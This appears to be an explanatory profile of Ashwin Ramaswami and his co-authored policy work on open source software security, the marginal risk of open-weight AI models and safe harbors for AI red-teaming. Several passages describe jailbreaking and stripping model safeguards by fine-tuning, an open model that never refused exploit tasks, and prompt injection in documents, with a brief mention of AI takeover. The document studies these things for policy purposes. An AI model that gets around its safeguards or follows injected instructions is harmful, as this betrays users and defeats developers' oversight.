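# Ashwin Ramaswami on open-weight model risks and safe harbors for AI evaluation

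## Who is Ashwin Ramaswami?

Ashwin Ramaswami is an American software engineer with a law degree who has worked on election security for the US government, run for the Georgia State Senate and co-founded a computer security company. In 2023 and 2024 he also co-wrote several papers on AI policy. Some concern the risks of AI models that anyone can download and alter. The others propose protecting outside researchers who test companies' AI systems. In 2021 he was the sole author of a report on the security of open source software, whose code anyone may use, change and share under its licence.

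Forbes' *These 26-Year-Old Founders Quit DHS* (2026) gave his age as 26 in March 2026, so he was a law student, a candidate for office, or both when the AI papers came out.

### Stanford, CISA and Georgetown

Ramaswami grew up in Johns Creek, a suburb north of Atlanta. His parents had emigrated from Tamil Nadu and both worked in IT. In an interview for Khabar's *Integrity First!*, he credited them with his early interest in coding. In the *AJC/ACC Voter Guide*, a candidate questionnaire (Ramaswami, 2024), he listed classes at Georgia Tech during high school, then computer science at Stanford (2017–2021) and law at Georgetown (2021–2024). At Stanford he became the student newspaper's first chief technology officer. He said in The Stanford Daily's *From Daily offices to State Senate* (2024) that a technical background let him help in places where he knew there would be no tech people, which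 fairly describes most of his later jobs.

In 2020, while still an undergraduate, he joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect elections and other critical infrastructure from cyberattack. He started as an intern and stayed on as a part-time employee into law school. According to NBC Los Angeles, he helped build a programme that helped local election officials defend their websites. The Org's career profile, *Ashwin Ramaswami*, also lists managing vulnerability notifications, which warn organisations about flaws in their systems. The later papers on AI testing deal with a similar process from the perspective of an outsider who has found a flaw and wants to report it without getting into trouble.

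Accounts of his seniority differ. His campaign website credited him with establishing and managing the election programme, The American Bazaar reported. His opponent said that "his only jobs have been internships," according to ABC News' *A Georgia Democrat seeks to unseat an indicted Trump elector*. That leaves out his paid part-time post. But The Org describes the programme as a pilot, and a part-time employee can run a pilot without being a senior official.

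While in law school, Ramaswami also worked at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, where he developed a grant programme for open source communities. (The Org dates this to 2021–2023, alongside the CISA job; Forbes places it after that job.) He also helped set up the Judicial Innovation Fellowship, which Georgetown University describes as an initiative to place technologists and service designers in state, local and tribal courts. In 2023 he worked on consumer protection as a fellow in the Georgia attorney general's office. He was well into a campaign when he graduated from Georgetown in May 2024.

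### The 2024 campaign

In December 2020, sixteen Georgia Republicans met and signed papers declaring themselves the state's presidential electors for Donald Trump, who had lost Georgia. Shawn Still was secretary of the meeting. He later won the state senate seat that covers Johns Creek, and in August 2023 Fulton County prosecutors charged him with seven counts, including racketeering, in the same case as Trump. He pleaded not guilty and said he had followed the advice of lawyers and party officials, who wanted to keep Trump's legal options open during a lawsuit over the result. A judge dismissed the whole case in November 2025.

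Ramaswami quit CISA after the indictment and ran against Still as a Democrat, basing his case on his work at the agency. He told NBC that he had spent three years protecting elections from hackers and had concluded that hackers were only part of the problem: "It's politicians falsely claiming that the election is rigged when it's not." He drew a similar lesson from November 2020, when Trump fired CISA's director for vouching for the security of the vote. He argued in The Georgetown Voice's *Georgetown Law student runs to unseat Georgia state senator indicted with Trump* (2024) that the wrong people in politics can undo the work of technologists in government.

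His campaign's technology proposals were modest and fairly specific. In the voter guide, he called for human-readable paper ballots, which a National Academies report had recommended, and for more state money for election audits and cybersecurity. He wanted to make it easier for government to hire people who understand technology. He also told voters that his policy research and advocacy had led to the introduction of a federal bill on open source security. But he said his top priority in office was expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

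AI played a very small part in the campaign. Ramaswami gave it one sentence in his op-ed *How We Can Take On Election Deniers and Prevent Another Jan. 6*, writing that AI threatens elections by offering new ways to generate and spread false news. As a remedy, he called for civil servants and young technologists who know how these tools work. He proposed no rule for AI developers. He told Khabar that AI, data privacy and online safety needed lawmakers who understand technology. He appears to have made no campaign statement on deepfakes.

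Ramaswami lost to Still on 5 November 2024. Ballotpedia's *Ashwin Ramaswami* lists 51,773 votes (53.6%) for Still and 44,863 for Ramaswami. Still's margin of about seven points was roughly half his margin in 2022. Ramaswami had raised $973,205, a large sum for a state legislative race.

### Corridor and Cognition

The next day Jack Cable, a friend from Stanford and former CISA colleague, called and proposed that they start a company. Cable had led CISA's Secure by Design initiative, an effort to get software companies to build security in from the start. Two months later, according to Forbes, the two had launched Corridor, with Cable as chief executive and Ramaswami as chief technology officer.

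Early on, Ramaswami told The American Bazaar that Corridor consisted of its two founders, an early product and a couple of customers. Axios' *Corridor raises $5.4M, hires Alex Stamos as security leader* (2025) reported the first funding round in August 2025, by which time the company had five employees. Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had met both founders when they were students. At that stage, Corridor's software used AI to look for vulnerabilities in customers' code and to sort reports from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws.

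By early 2026 Corridor's product had shifted to checking code as it was written. AI agents were now writing much of its customers' code, and the software warned of flaws before anything went live. In March Corridor (2026) announced that it had raised a further $25 million at a valuation of $200 million. The investors included individuals from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, and from Cognition, which makes the AI software engineering agent Devin.

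Seven months later Corridor became part of Cognition. In *Corridor is Joining Cognition*, Cable and Ramaswami (2026) announced on 28 October that they would work on Devin Security, a product that finds, ranks and repairs vulnerabilities. They gave no price and no new job titles. Ramaswami's Stanford profile still lists his pre-deal title at Corridor. Stamos had already joined Cognition in September. On 3 December Cognition (2026) announced that it had raised over $3 billion at a $78 billion valuation. It named securing the world's software as one of its two priorities and said about a fifth of all Devin sessions were security work.

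Ramaswami now has a commercial interest in AI security, which matters when reading his recent statements. He and Cable wrote in October that AI agents can now carry out an entire attack, and that the next 6–12 months are the most consequential period in the history of cybersecurity. They may well be right, but they were also announcing a product that companies are more likely to buy if they believe these claims.

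It is harder to say whether this interest would favour or oppose models that anyone can download. Cognition's *Devin Security* (2026) advertises deep scans that run on Anthropic's Claude Mythos and other advanced models, and a selling point is that customers need no separate access to them. Free and equally capable models would weaken that selling point, but they would also cut Cognition's costs and help attackers, which tends to increase sales of defences. Ramaswami's public remarks since 2025 concern AI in cyberattack and defence generally and do not single out downloadable models. This concern does not apply to the papers, since the last of them came out before Corridor existed.

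### The terms in the papers

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a very broad body of data, that people adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind chatbots and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them, suitable hardware and some skill can run the model and change how it behaves by training it further.

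The field is divided over whether developers should release their models' weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), the longest work on this question that Ramaswami co-authored, defines an open foundation model as one whose weights are widely available. Such models are more commonly called open-weight models. All other models count as closed, and outsiders can use them only through the developer's own service, if at all. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this two-way split is reductive, since developers release models in many partial ways.

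Their definition is less strict than that of "open source", because a model still counts as open if the developer keeps the training data and code private and attaches a licence that forbids certain uses. Unlike a company that runs a closed model, a company that has published its weights cannot by default watch how people use the model or cut off someone who abuses it, and it cannot recall the copies. Limits on who may have the weights are also hard to enforce, as Meta found with its LLaMA 1 model in March 2023. Users can also retrain the model to remove the safety behaviour the developer put in, although Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed models have a similar weakness where the developer lets customers fine-tune them (train them further on examples of their own). The co-authors use the term "marginal risk" for how much danger all this adds to what closed models and web search already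 make possible.

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. For example, a red teamer might look for wordings that get a chatbot to give instructions its developer has forbidden. Anyone can do this on a private copy of an open-weight model, but testing a closed model requires an account, and the attempts can look just like the abuse that the company's rules prohibit. The company might suspend the account or even sue. The proposed safe harbor is a promise by the company not to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith.

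### Whose views are in the papers?

Ramaswami is not the first author of any of the AI papers. He is fifth of ten on *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, the December 2023 policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues. He is also fifth of the same ten on the article of the same name published in *Science* in October 2024, less than four weeks before the election. He is fifth of 25 on the societal impact paper, which gives his affiliation as Georgetown, and fourth of 23 on the 2024 safe harbor paper. He is fourth of eight on a shorter post announcing the safe harbor proposal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ashwin Ramaswami*.

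Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Ramaswami take the first five places on every one of these works, in varying order. They seem to be a standing team, and Ramaswami is unlikely to have been a token co-author. He is also still affiliated with the Stanford programme of Percy Liang, a computer scientist who co-authored all of these works.

The author lists don't show which ideas were Ramaswami's. The societal impact paper marks Kapoor and Bommasani at the top as equal contributors, and MINT Lab's *On the Marginal Risk of Open Foundation Models* names them as its leaders. Ramaswami was not one of the five co-authors who wrote a post explaining that paper to a wider public. He was a law student who had handled vulnerability notifications for the government, so he may have supplied the legal half of the safe harbor proposal, but being one of 23 people listed is not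 evidence that he did.

A co-author accepts the published text as a whole and can fairly be asked to defend it. Co-authorship is weaker evidence that the person would state each claim as strongly or would have reached it alone. With 25 signatories from universities, companies and advocacy groups, some of the wording is probably a compromise. Corridor later used the papers as a credential, telling investors and customers that its chief technology officer had "published research on AI and foundation models at Stanford." That is a claim about his expertise and doesn't show what he thinks now.

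Most of Ramaswami's own writing is campaign answers meant to win votes and company announcements meant to win customers. He wrote the latest announcement with Cable. The 2021 report on open source software is his only substantial policy work as sole author.

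## What did Ramaswami propose for open source security, and does it carry over to AI?

Ramaswami (2021), in *Securing Open Source Software at the Source*, proposed that the US government list the open source software the country most depends on and pay to make it more secure. Plaintext Group, a technology policy initiative at Schmidt Futures, published the eight-page report that June. It doesn't mention AI. Nine people endorsed it in a personal capacity, including Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School and Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Three of the nine worked at Schmidt Futures.

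### The case for public money

The argument starts from how much software depends on open source. Synopsys, a software company, had found open source components in more than 98% of the codebases it audited (a codebase is all the source code for a piece of software), and 75% of the code was open source, up from 36% in 2015. The software that one company audits isn't a random sample, but *Securing the Open Frontier* (Neaher, 2025) gives a similar estimate, that open source makes up 80–90% of all existing software.

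Volunteers maintain much open source code, and Ramaswami argued that they don't always put security first. He cited a 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers. Unpaid maintainers, the people who run a project and decide which changes go in, said security fixes were among the contributions they most wanted from outsiders, but outsiders had little interest in making them. Maintainers preferred to work on new features and described security in terms such as "soul-withering chore." In a 2018 survey, 44% of maintainers said they had never run a security audit of their code.

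He then gave two examples of the harm from flaws in open source software. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a volunteer-run library that handles secure communications, exposed about 500,000 websites. In 2017 Chinese military hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open source web framework. The breach exposed the personal data of 147 million people, and Equifax agreed to a $425 million settlement.

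Heartbleed fits the argument well because OpenSSL then had a budget of $2,000 and four developers, only one of them full-time (Sharma, Meyers and Howison, 2022, *The Securing Open Source Software Act Is Good*). Equifax is a poor example because it hadn't installed a fix that Apache had released about two months before the break-in, so more money for Apache probably wouldn't have prevented it.

Ramaswami also pointed to attacks on SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange, both closed products with paid staff, and concluded that open source needed support all the more. One could equally conclude that paid staff don't guarantee security. He closed by comparing open source to roads and bridges. "We wouldn't rely solely on private companies and philanthropies" to maintain those, he argued, so we shouldn't rely on them alone for open source. This is the standard argument for public goods, since everyone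 benefits from a secure OpenSSL but each user would rather somebody else paid for it.

### A catalogue, a fund and a center

The proposed catalogue would rank open source components by criticality (roughly, how much depends on them) and vulnerability (how likely they are to have serious flaws). CISA would work out which components matter most to critical infrastructure, and the standards agency NIST would help write the criteria. Ramaswami suggested counting a component's users and full-time developers, measuring the complexity of its code, and checking how often people update and download it. He modelled the catalogue on the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public list of known flaws. Unlike that database, the catalogue could list a neglected component before anyone had found a flaw in it.

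Critical components that lacked enough support would then qualify for money. An emergency fund would pay for bug bounties and for repairs to specific software. Ramaswami gave the example of the Django Fellowship, which pays developers to sort bug reports and manage security releases for the web framework Django. Another fund would support training and research for open source as a whole.

To run all this, he wanted Congress to create a Center for Open Source Software Infrastructure and Security, either in the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) or in CISA. He adapted the idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that in 2020 had proposed federal centers for testing critical technology.

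The report gives no budget for the Center, and its evidence that public money works is mixed. A European Commission bug bounty had led to fixes for dozens of serious flaws, but a claimed 200% return on GeoNode, an open source mapping project, is weak evidence about security.

### What Congress did

Ramaswami hoped the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2022 would include the Center, but it didn't. By February 2022, Loomis and Wolff were urging Congress in *Defending Fire* (2022) to create a similar center through another bill, the America COMPETES Act. That October, the commission's successor, CSC 2.0, used its *Annex to CSC FY23 NDAA Conference Letter* (2022) to mark the centers as a high priority for the next defence bill, but that attempt also failed.

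Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a separate bill in April 2023. It offered $42 million in the first year and allowed grants to individual maintainers, according to The Record's *Bill proposes new DHS centers for testing security of critical government tech* (2023). LegiScan's *Critical Technology Security Centers Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after the bill's referral to subcommittees on the day Torres introduced it. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) still rates the commission's recommendation as only partially implemented, counting some infrastructure money that went to DHS as partial progress.

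A flaw in Log4j, an open source logging tool, had given Congress a reason to act. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers take full control of a system remotely. Herr (2022), who endorsed Ramaswami's report, explained in Senate testimony that many organisations struggled to find Log4j because other programs often contained it several layers deep. A catalogue of critical components might have helped them find it.

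In September 2022 Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced the Securing Open Source Software Act. It would have required CISA to publish a method for rating the risk of open source components, apply it to the software federal agencies use at least every two years, and produce ranked lists. The required factors included how widely people use a component and how many maintainers it has. These requirements are close to the catalogue Ramaswami proposed, but the bill did not include his fund.

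Ramaswami contributed to an analysis of the bill for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In it, Dolan, Osborne and Wheeler (2022), in *The United States Securing Open Source Software Act*, welcomed the risk assessments and the attention to the open source community but made two complaints:

- The bill singled out open source, though closed software has flaws too. If only open source carried extra checks, agencies might find closed software cheaper to adopt.
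- It left out public funding for security work on critical projects, which would benefit every kind of user.

The complaint about funding matches what Ramaswami had written a year earlier, though the byline doesn't show which parts were his. The complaint about singling out open source is harder to reconcile with his proposal, which also covered only open source. Perhaps the difference is that a project could get money from being on his list but might get only scrutiny from being on the bill's.

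The overlap makes it plausible that this was the bill Ramaswami later told Georgia voters his research and advocacy had brought about, though he may have meant the Torres bill. But Peters was responding to Log4j, and Torres's office credited the Solarium Commission, so Ramaswami was at most one influence among several.

The Act never became law. Peters reintroduced it in 2023, and the last step recorded in ProPublica's *Securing Open Source Software Act of 2023* (2023) is its placement on the Senate calendar that May. Cost was probably not the main obstacle, since CBO's *S. 917, Securing Open Source Software Act of 2023* (2023) estimated it at $52 million over about five years. CISA pursued some of the same goals in its own roadmap.

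The Biden administration also asked the public for ideas and received 107 responses. According to the White House's *Summary of the 2023 Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2024), respondents wanted the government to identify the most critical projects and pay independent developers directly. These two measures make up much of Ramaswami's 2021 proposal. Several respondents pointed to Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund as a model.

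### Where this stands in 2026

The US still appears to have neither the center nor a dedicated federal fund for maintainers. Some of what Ramaswami wanted to build on has weakened. CSC 2.0 reports that the National Vulnerability Database, his model for the catalogue, had a backlog of nearly 15,000 flaws in August 2025. *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 CISA issued a guide for federal agencies on patching, assessing risk and taking part in open source projects. The government has also announced Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse that uses AI. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said its promises were overblown but it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

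AI has also made the bug bounties in Ramaswami's emergency fund look less valuable than they did in 2021, and the salaries look more valuable. Finding possible flaws now takes little effort, but checking and fixing them still takes a maintainer's time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open source projects. AI coding tools are also adding to the code that maintainers must review, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

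The general case for funding open source has, if anything, grown stronger. Quintin (2026) made it again in October in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, after outages drew attention to PHP, the open source language behind nearly 70% of websites.

### Would liability work better?

Sharma and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures and funding are enough. Apache's volunteers fixed Log4j quickly, yet nine months later 30% of the applications that used it still contained a vulnerable version. The companies selling those applications had little reason to update them. Customers often didn't know which components they were getting, and had no legal right to software free of known flaws.

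Sharma and colleagues would put legal responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That is usually the commercial vendor, which is best placed to know what its product contains. The law would require vendors to scan for flaws and update affected components, and in some cases to send the update to customers, much as a carmaker recalls a defective part. Volunteers would not be liable for what others build with their code. They also expect liability to bring in money, because a vendor facing lawsuits may find it cheaper to help fix a component at its source.

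A duty to remove known flaws would have addressed Log4j and Equifax better than a federal fund. It would have been less useful against Heartbleed, because it doesn't cover flaws that nobody has found, and vendors might still leave the search for those to each other. The two remedies are compatible, and Sharma and colleagues also want government support for maintainers. Ramaswami doesn't discuss liability in his report.

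The Biden administration planned to develop a liability law with Congress, according to CSC 2.0's *2023 Annual Report on Implementation* (2023), but no law followed. In January 2025 Biden ordered federal contractors to submit evidence that their software was secure, and Trump removed that requirement in June. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, places liability on the company that sells a product containing open source code. Neaher explains that developers who don't sell their work are exempt.

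### Does the comparison with AI hold?

In their 2023 policy brief, Bommasani and colleagues, including Ramaswami, call open-weight models "reminiscent of, but not the same as, open-source software". They note that developers build models from datasets as well as code, and that many open-weight licences carry restrictions that an open source licence may not. Meta, for example, restricted use of its Llama 2 model by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

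The difference in how people make models matters more for security. A programmer can read the faulty code behind the Heartbleed bug and correct it, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way and reliably edit out a dangerous ability. Developers mostly change a model's behaviour by training it further, which may not remove the ability and may damage others. If the developer has kept the training data private, outsiders can't rebuild the model without the problem either.

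Maintainers can patch code at the source, but nobody can recall old copies, just as nobody can recall released model weights. Neaher notes that Apache issued a patch for Log4j immediately and that people then had to correct the existing copies one by one. Patching works, to the extent that it does, because the person running flawed software is usually a potential victim and wants the fix. Someone using a model to produce abuse images wants the version with the weakest safeguards, and will keep it even if the developer publishes a safer one.

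Bommasani and colleagues write in the brief that there is no empirical evidence that open source software is less secure than closed software. That comparison concerns flaws that an attacker exploits against the software's user. The record of open source software offers much less reassurance about the main worry with open weights, which is that the user is the attacker.

The lessons from open source security apply fairly well to AI when users are honest. Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model that follows malicious instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The hospital would want a corrected version and would need to know that one existed. A public catalogue of the models used in hospitals, utilities and government agencies would help, and Ramaswami's measures of criticality would need little change. The catalogue would be a poor guide to misuse, though, because a model with few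 users can still be dangerous.

The argument for paying maintainers applies less well to open-weight AI. Some open-weight developers are small non-profits, but others are companies the size of Meta, which can afford to test their own models. Public money for independent testing would be easier to justify.

The brief's position on liability is partly in line with that of Sharma and colleagues. Bommasani and colleagues warn against making developers of open models liable for what others do with them, just as Sharma and colleagues would spare the volunteers who write open source code. Vendor liability could work for AI products: a company that sells a medical chatbot built on an open-weight model would be liable for the chatbot. But when a criminal runs the same model at home, there is no vendor, so sparing the developer leaves only the criminal to hold responsible. Meta also has a weaker claim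 to leniency than four people maintaining OpenSSL on $2,000.

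## How much risk do open-weight models add?

In three works between December 2023 and October 2024, Ramaswami and his co-authors argued that there was little good evidence that open-weight models add much risk. Sexual images of real people and of children were the main exception. They concluded that governments should be slow to restrict these models and look first for other ways to prevent the harm.

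In the policy brief, which came first, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the evidence on each kind of misuse, usually in a paragraph, and warned against several proposed laws. Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues listed what makes open models different and set out a six-step procedure for assessing their risks. Bommasani and colleagues also made their policy argument in the peer-reviewed *Science* article, where they focused on how laws that never mention open models can still burden their developers more than developers of closed models.

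### What openness changes

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties of open models: more people can get them, users can customise them more deeply, users can run them on their own machines, developers can't recall them once released, and developers can't police their use. These properties produce both the benefits and the risks. For example, running a model locally lets hospitals keep patient records private, but it also lets criminals keep their prompts private.

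Most of the benefits they claim come with a caveat:

- **Control.** Users, and not only a few companies, can decide what a model may do. (This is also how people remove safeguards.)
- **Innovation.** Firms can adapt a model to their own data or to a language such as Thai. But open developers rarely see the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their models.
- **Science.** Some research requires the weights, and closed developers regularly retire models, which makes experiments impossible to repeat. But tracing where a model's biases come from also requires the training data, which most open developers keep private.
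- **Transparency.** Open developers scored about 20 percentage points higher on a 2023 transparency index, which several of the same co-authors compiled. Weights alone reveal nothing about working conditions or about how people use the model.
- **Competition.** A small company can build on Llama 2 without paying the roughly $6 million it would have cost to train. That does nothing to loosen the concentrated market for chips.

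Kapoor and colleagues admit that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented, and they ask competition regulators to measure it. They hold claims about risk to a stricter standard, expecting critics to show exactly what risk openness adds.

### Marginal risk in six steps

The procedure comes from threat modelling, a standard exercise in computer security. Someone who thinks open models make a certain harm worse should:

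1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 successful scams a year when criminals have only web search. Closed chatbots raise the number to 1,300, and an open-weight model then raises it to 1,350. The open model has added 50 scams to a world that already had closed chatbots. But someone who uses web search as the baseline will count 350 added scams, and may well want a ban if they blame open models for all of them.

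Now suppose the closed developers improve their safeguards, so that closed chatbots alone would lead to only 1,050 scams. The criminals switch to the open model and the total stays at 1,350. The open model now adds 300 scams, six times as many as before, even though it hasn't changed. An estimate of marginal risk can therefore go out of date when other models change.

Kapoor and colleagues allow either baseline, as well as hypothetical ones. They also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can get around their safeguards too.

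### What was wrong with the earlier studies?

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse: spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, bioweapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They marked each step as complete, partial or absent, and found six of the seven studies incomplete.

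The bioweapons study, by Gopal and colleagues at MIT (2023), got full marks only for identifying the threat. It got the lowest mark for evidence of marginal risk, because Gopal and colleagues hadn't compared the model's help with what anyone could find online. They also hadn't checked whether a user could get the same help from a closed model by jailbreaking or fine-tuning it. They had nonetheless advised policymakers to avoid the spread of model weights. RAND and OpenAI later made the comparison with web search. Kapoor and colleagues report that neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

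Thiel and colleagues (2023), who studied child abuse material, got full marks on every step. They measured the starting point, finding that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also showed that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and that users had disabled its watermark. Finally, they explained what openness added, including the extra work for police and moderators, who must distinguish real children from a growing number of realistic fakes.

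The six-out-of-seven result comes from a small sample that the co-authors chose themselves. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, before most of the models at issue existed. Kapoor and colleagues say an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. These studies failed to establish that open models add risk, which is a much weaker result than finding that they add little.

### Hacking and fake nudes

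Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in code. Attackers have long had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until it fails. When the researchers gave ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 code containing a real flaw, both identified it. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, but an attacker's request to find a flaw looks much like a defender's. Defenders can also run the same models on their own code before attackers do.

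Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way, and rated the marginal risk low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The second case was digitally altered intimate images. People had made these with Photoshop for years, and a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. But open image models made the problem considerably worse. Someone can fine-tune one to depict a specific person, then share the fine-tuned model with people who have no technical skill. The developer of a closed image generator can block such requests, but users of Stable Diffusion, an open model, easily got around its filters.

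Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop their spread. They favoured action against models tailored to make such images and against the sites that distribute them, though offenders can move to encrypted or anonymous services.

Open-weight models add more risk for fake nudes than for bug-hunting, mainly because closed models offered real protection against fake nudes and little against bug-hunting. Another reason is that a company can protect itself by running the attacker's model on its own code, while the victim of a fake nude gains nothing from having the same image generator.

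### What should governments do?

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should often act at "choke points" downstream of the model. A propagandist can write false stories without AI but needs a platform to spread them, so the platforms are a better target. Someone building a bioweapon needs biological materials and a lab, which is a reason to screen people who order genetic sequences. A phishing email has to get past spam filters and the protections in the victim's operating system.

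They also warned against three duties that open developers would struggle to meet, or that would miss the harm:

- **Liability for what users do.** The threat of lawsuits over misuse they can't prevent might discourage open developers from releasing anything.
- **Watermarking.** A law could require developers to make their models mark everything they generate, but today's watermarks for text don't survive fine-tuning.
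- **Licensing.** Some proposals would require a licence for models that take a great deal of computing power to train. The image models behind the best-documented harms take far less.

The point about licensing is right for images, but it doesn't apply to cyberattacks and biology, where the worry is about the most capable models. A computing threshold would cover many of those, at least until developers learned to build them with less computing power. The point about liability is also limited, because a developer that can't control a model after release has more reason to test it thoroughly beforehand. A law could require that testing without making the developer liable for everything users do.

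### Did the US government agree?

NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, wrote the report on open weights that President Biden had ordered in October 2023. It cited the brief in its call for public comments. In the report, released in July 2024, NTIA used the idea of marginal risk and reached much the same conclusion as the brief, that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions on model weights. NTIA also agreed that the most effective measures would often be downstream.

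NTIA went further than the co-authors in preparing for the evidence to change. It said the evidence didn't rule out restrictions ever being appropriate, and wanted the government to keep the option. It recommended setting thresholds for each risk in advance, with possible responses ready. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Restrictions work best before that time runs out, because nobody can remove an ability from circulation afterwards.

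California's legislature took a different approach a month later. It passed SB 1047, a safety bill that focused on developers' liability rather than downstream uses, as Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* explains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Objections to the framework

Small increases in risk can add up. If ten open models in a row each raise the number of scams by 5% (another invented figure), no single release looks alarming, but together they raise scams by 63%. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave this warning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its open model gpt-oss, and advised developers to consider absolute risk too. The framework does let an analyst hold the baseline fixed, say at the world before any open models, so that the analysis counts the whole increase. But a company deciding on a release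 will naturally compare its model with those already out, so somebody else has to track the total, which was the purpose of NTIA's thresholds.

A second worry is that demanding evidence favours release, because developers keep publishing weights while researchers look for proof of harm. Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof on regulators, writing that burdensome policies need "sufficient justification". In an analysis, the California Assembly quoted a warning that early measures may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared". Defenders of the framework can answer that restrictions also do harm, and NTIA argued that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues add that low marginal risk today doesn't guarantee low risk later. These are good answers for harms that build up visibly, as fake nudes did,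 but they are much less convincing for a pandemic, because the first clear evidence might be the pandemic itself.

Release is also irreversible, as the co-authors emphasise, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. None of the six steps accounts for this directly. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that they never offered a complete guide to release decisions, since their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or consider the downsides of keeping a model closed. That's fair, but it means a finding of low marginal risk isn't enough to justify a release.

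Finally, Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. That makes sense in a paper about misuse, because their framework's first step is to identify the attacker, and in a takeover the attacker would be the AI. But openness also affects takeover risk. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open model that behaves dangerously, as a company can with a closed one. However, open weights also let many more researchers look for the problem in advance. A low misuse score doesn't show which effect is larger.

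### What have tests found since?

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 is a good example of marginal-risk analysis. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to refuse almost no requests, which preserved its abilities. Then they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles.

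In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It generally did slightly better than existing open models. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. The hacking version also scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached the "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

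The choice of baselines affects how risky gpt-oss looks. For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, because they assumed attackers could get past the ordinary version's safeguards. If those safeguards mostly hold, the release added more risk than the comparison suggests. But Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, which overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to release the model.

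Open models have improved a lot since. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind the best closed models in November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from four months earlier. On a test of how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI checked for refusals on ten such tasks, and GLM-5.2 never refused to help.

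The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open models were cheaper too. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it matched.

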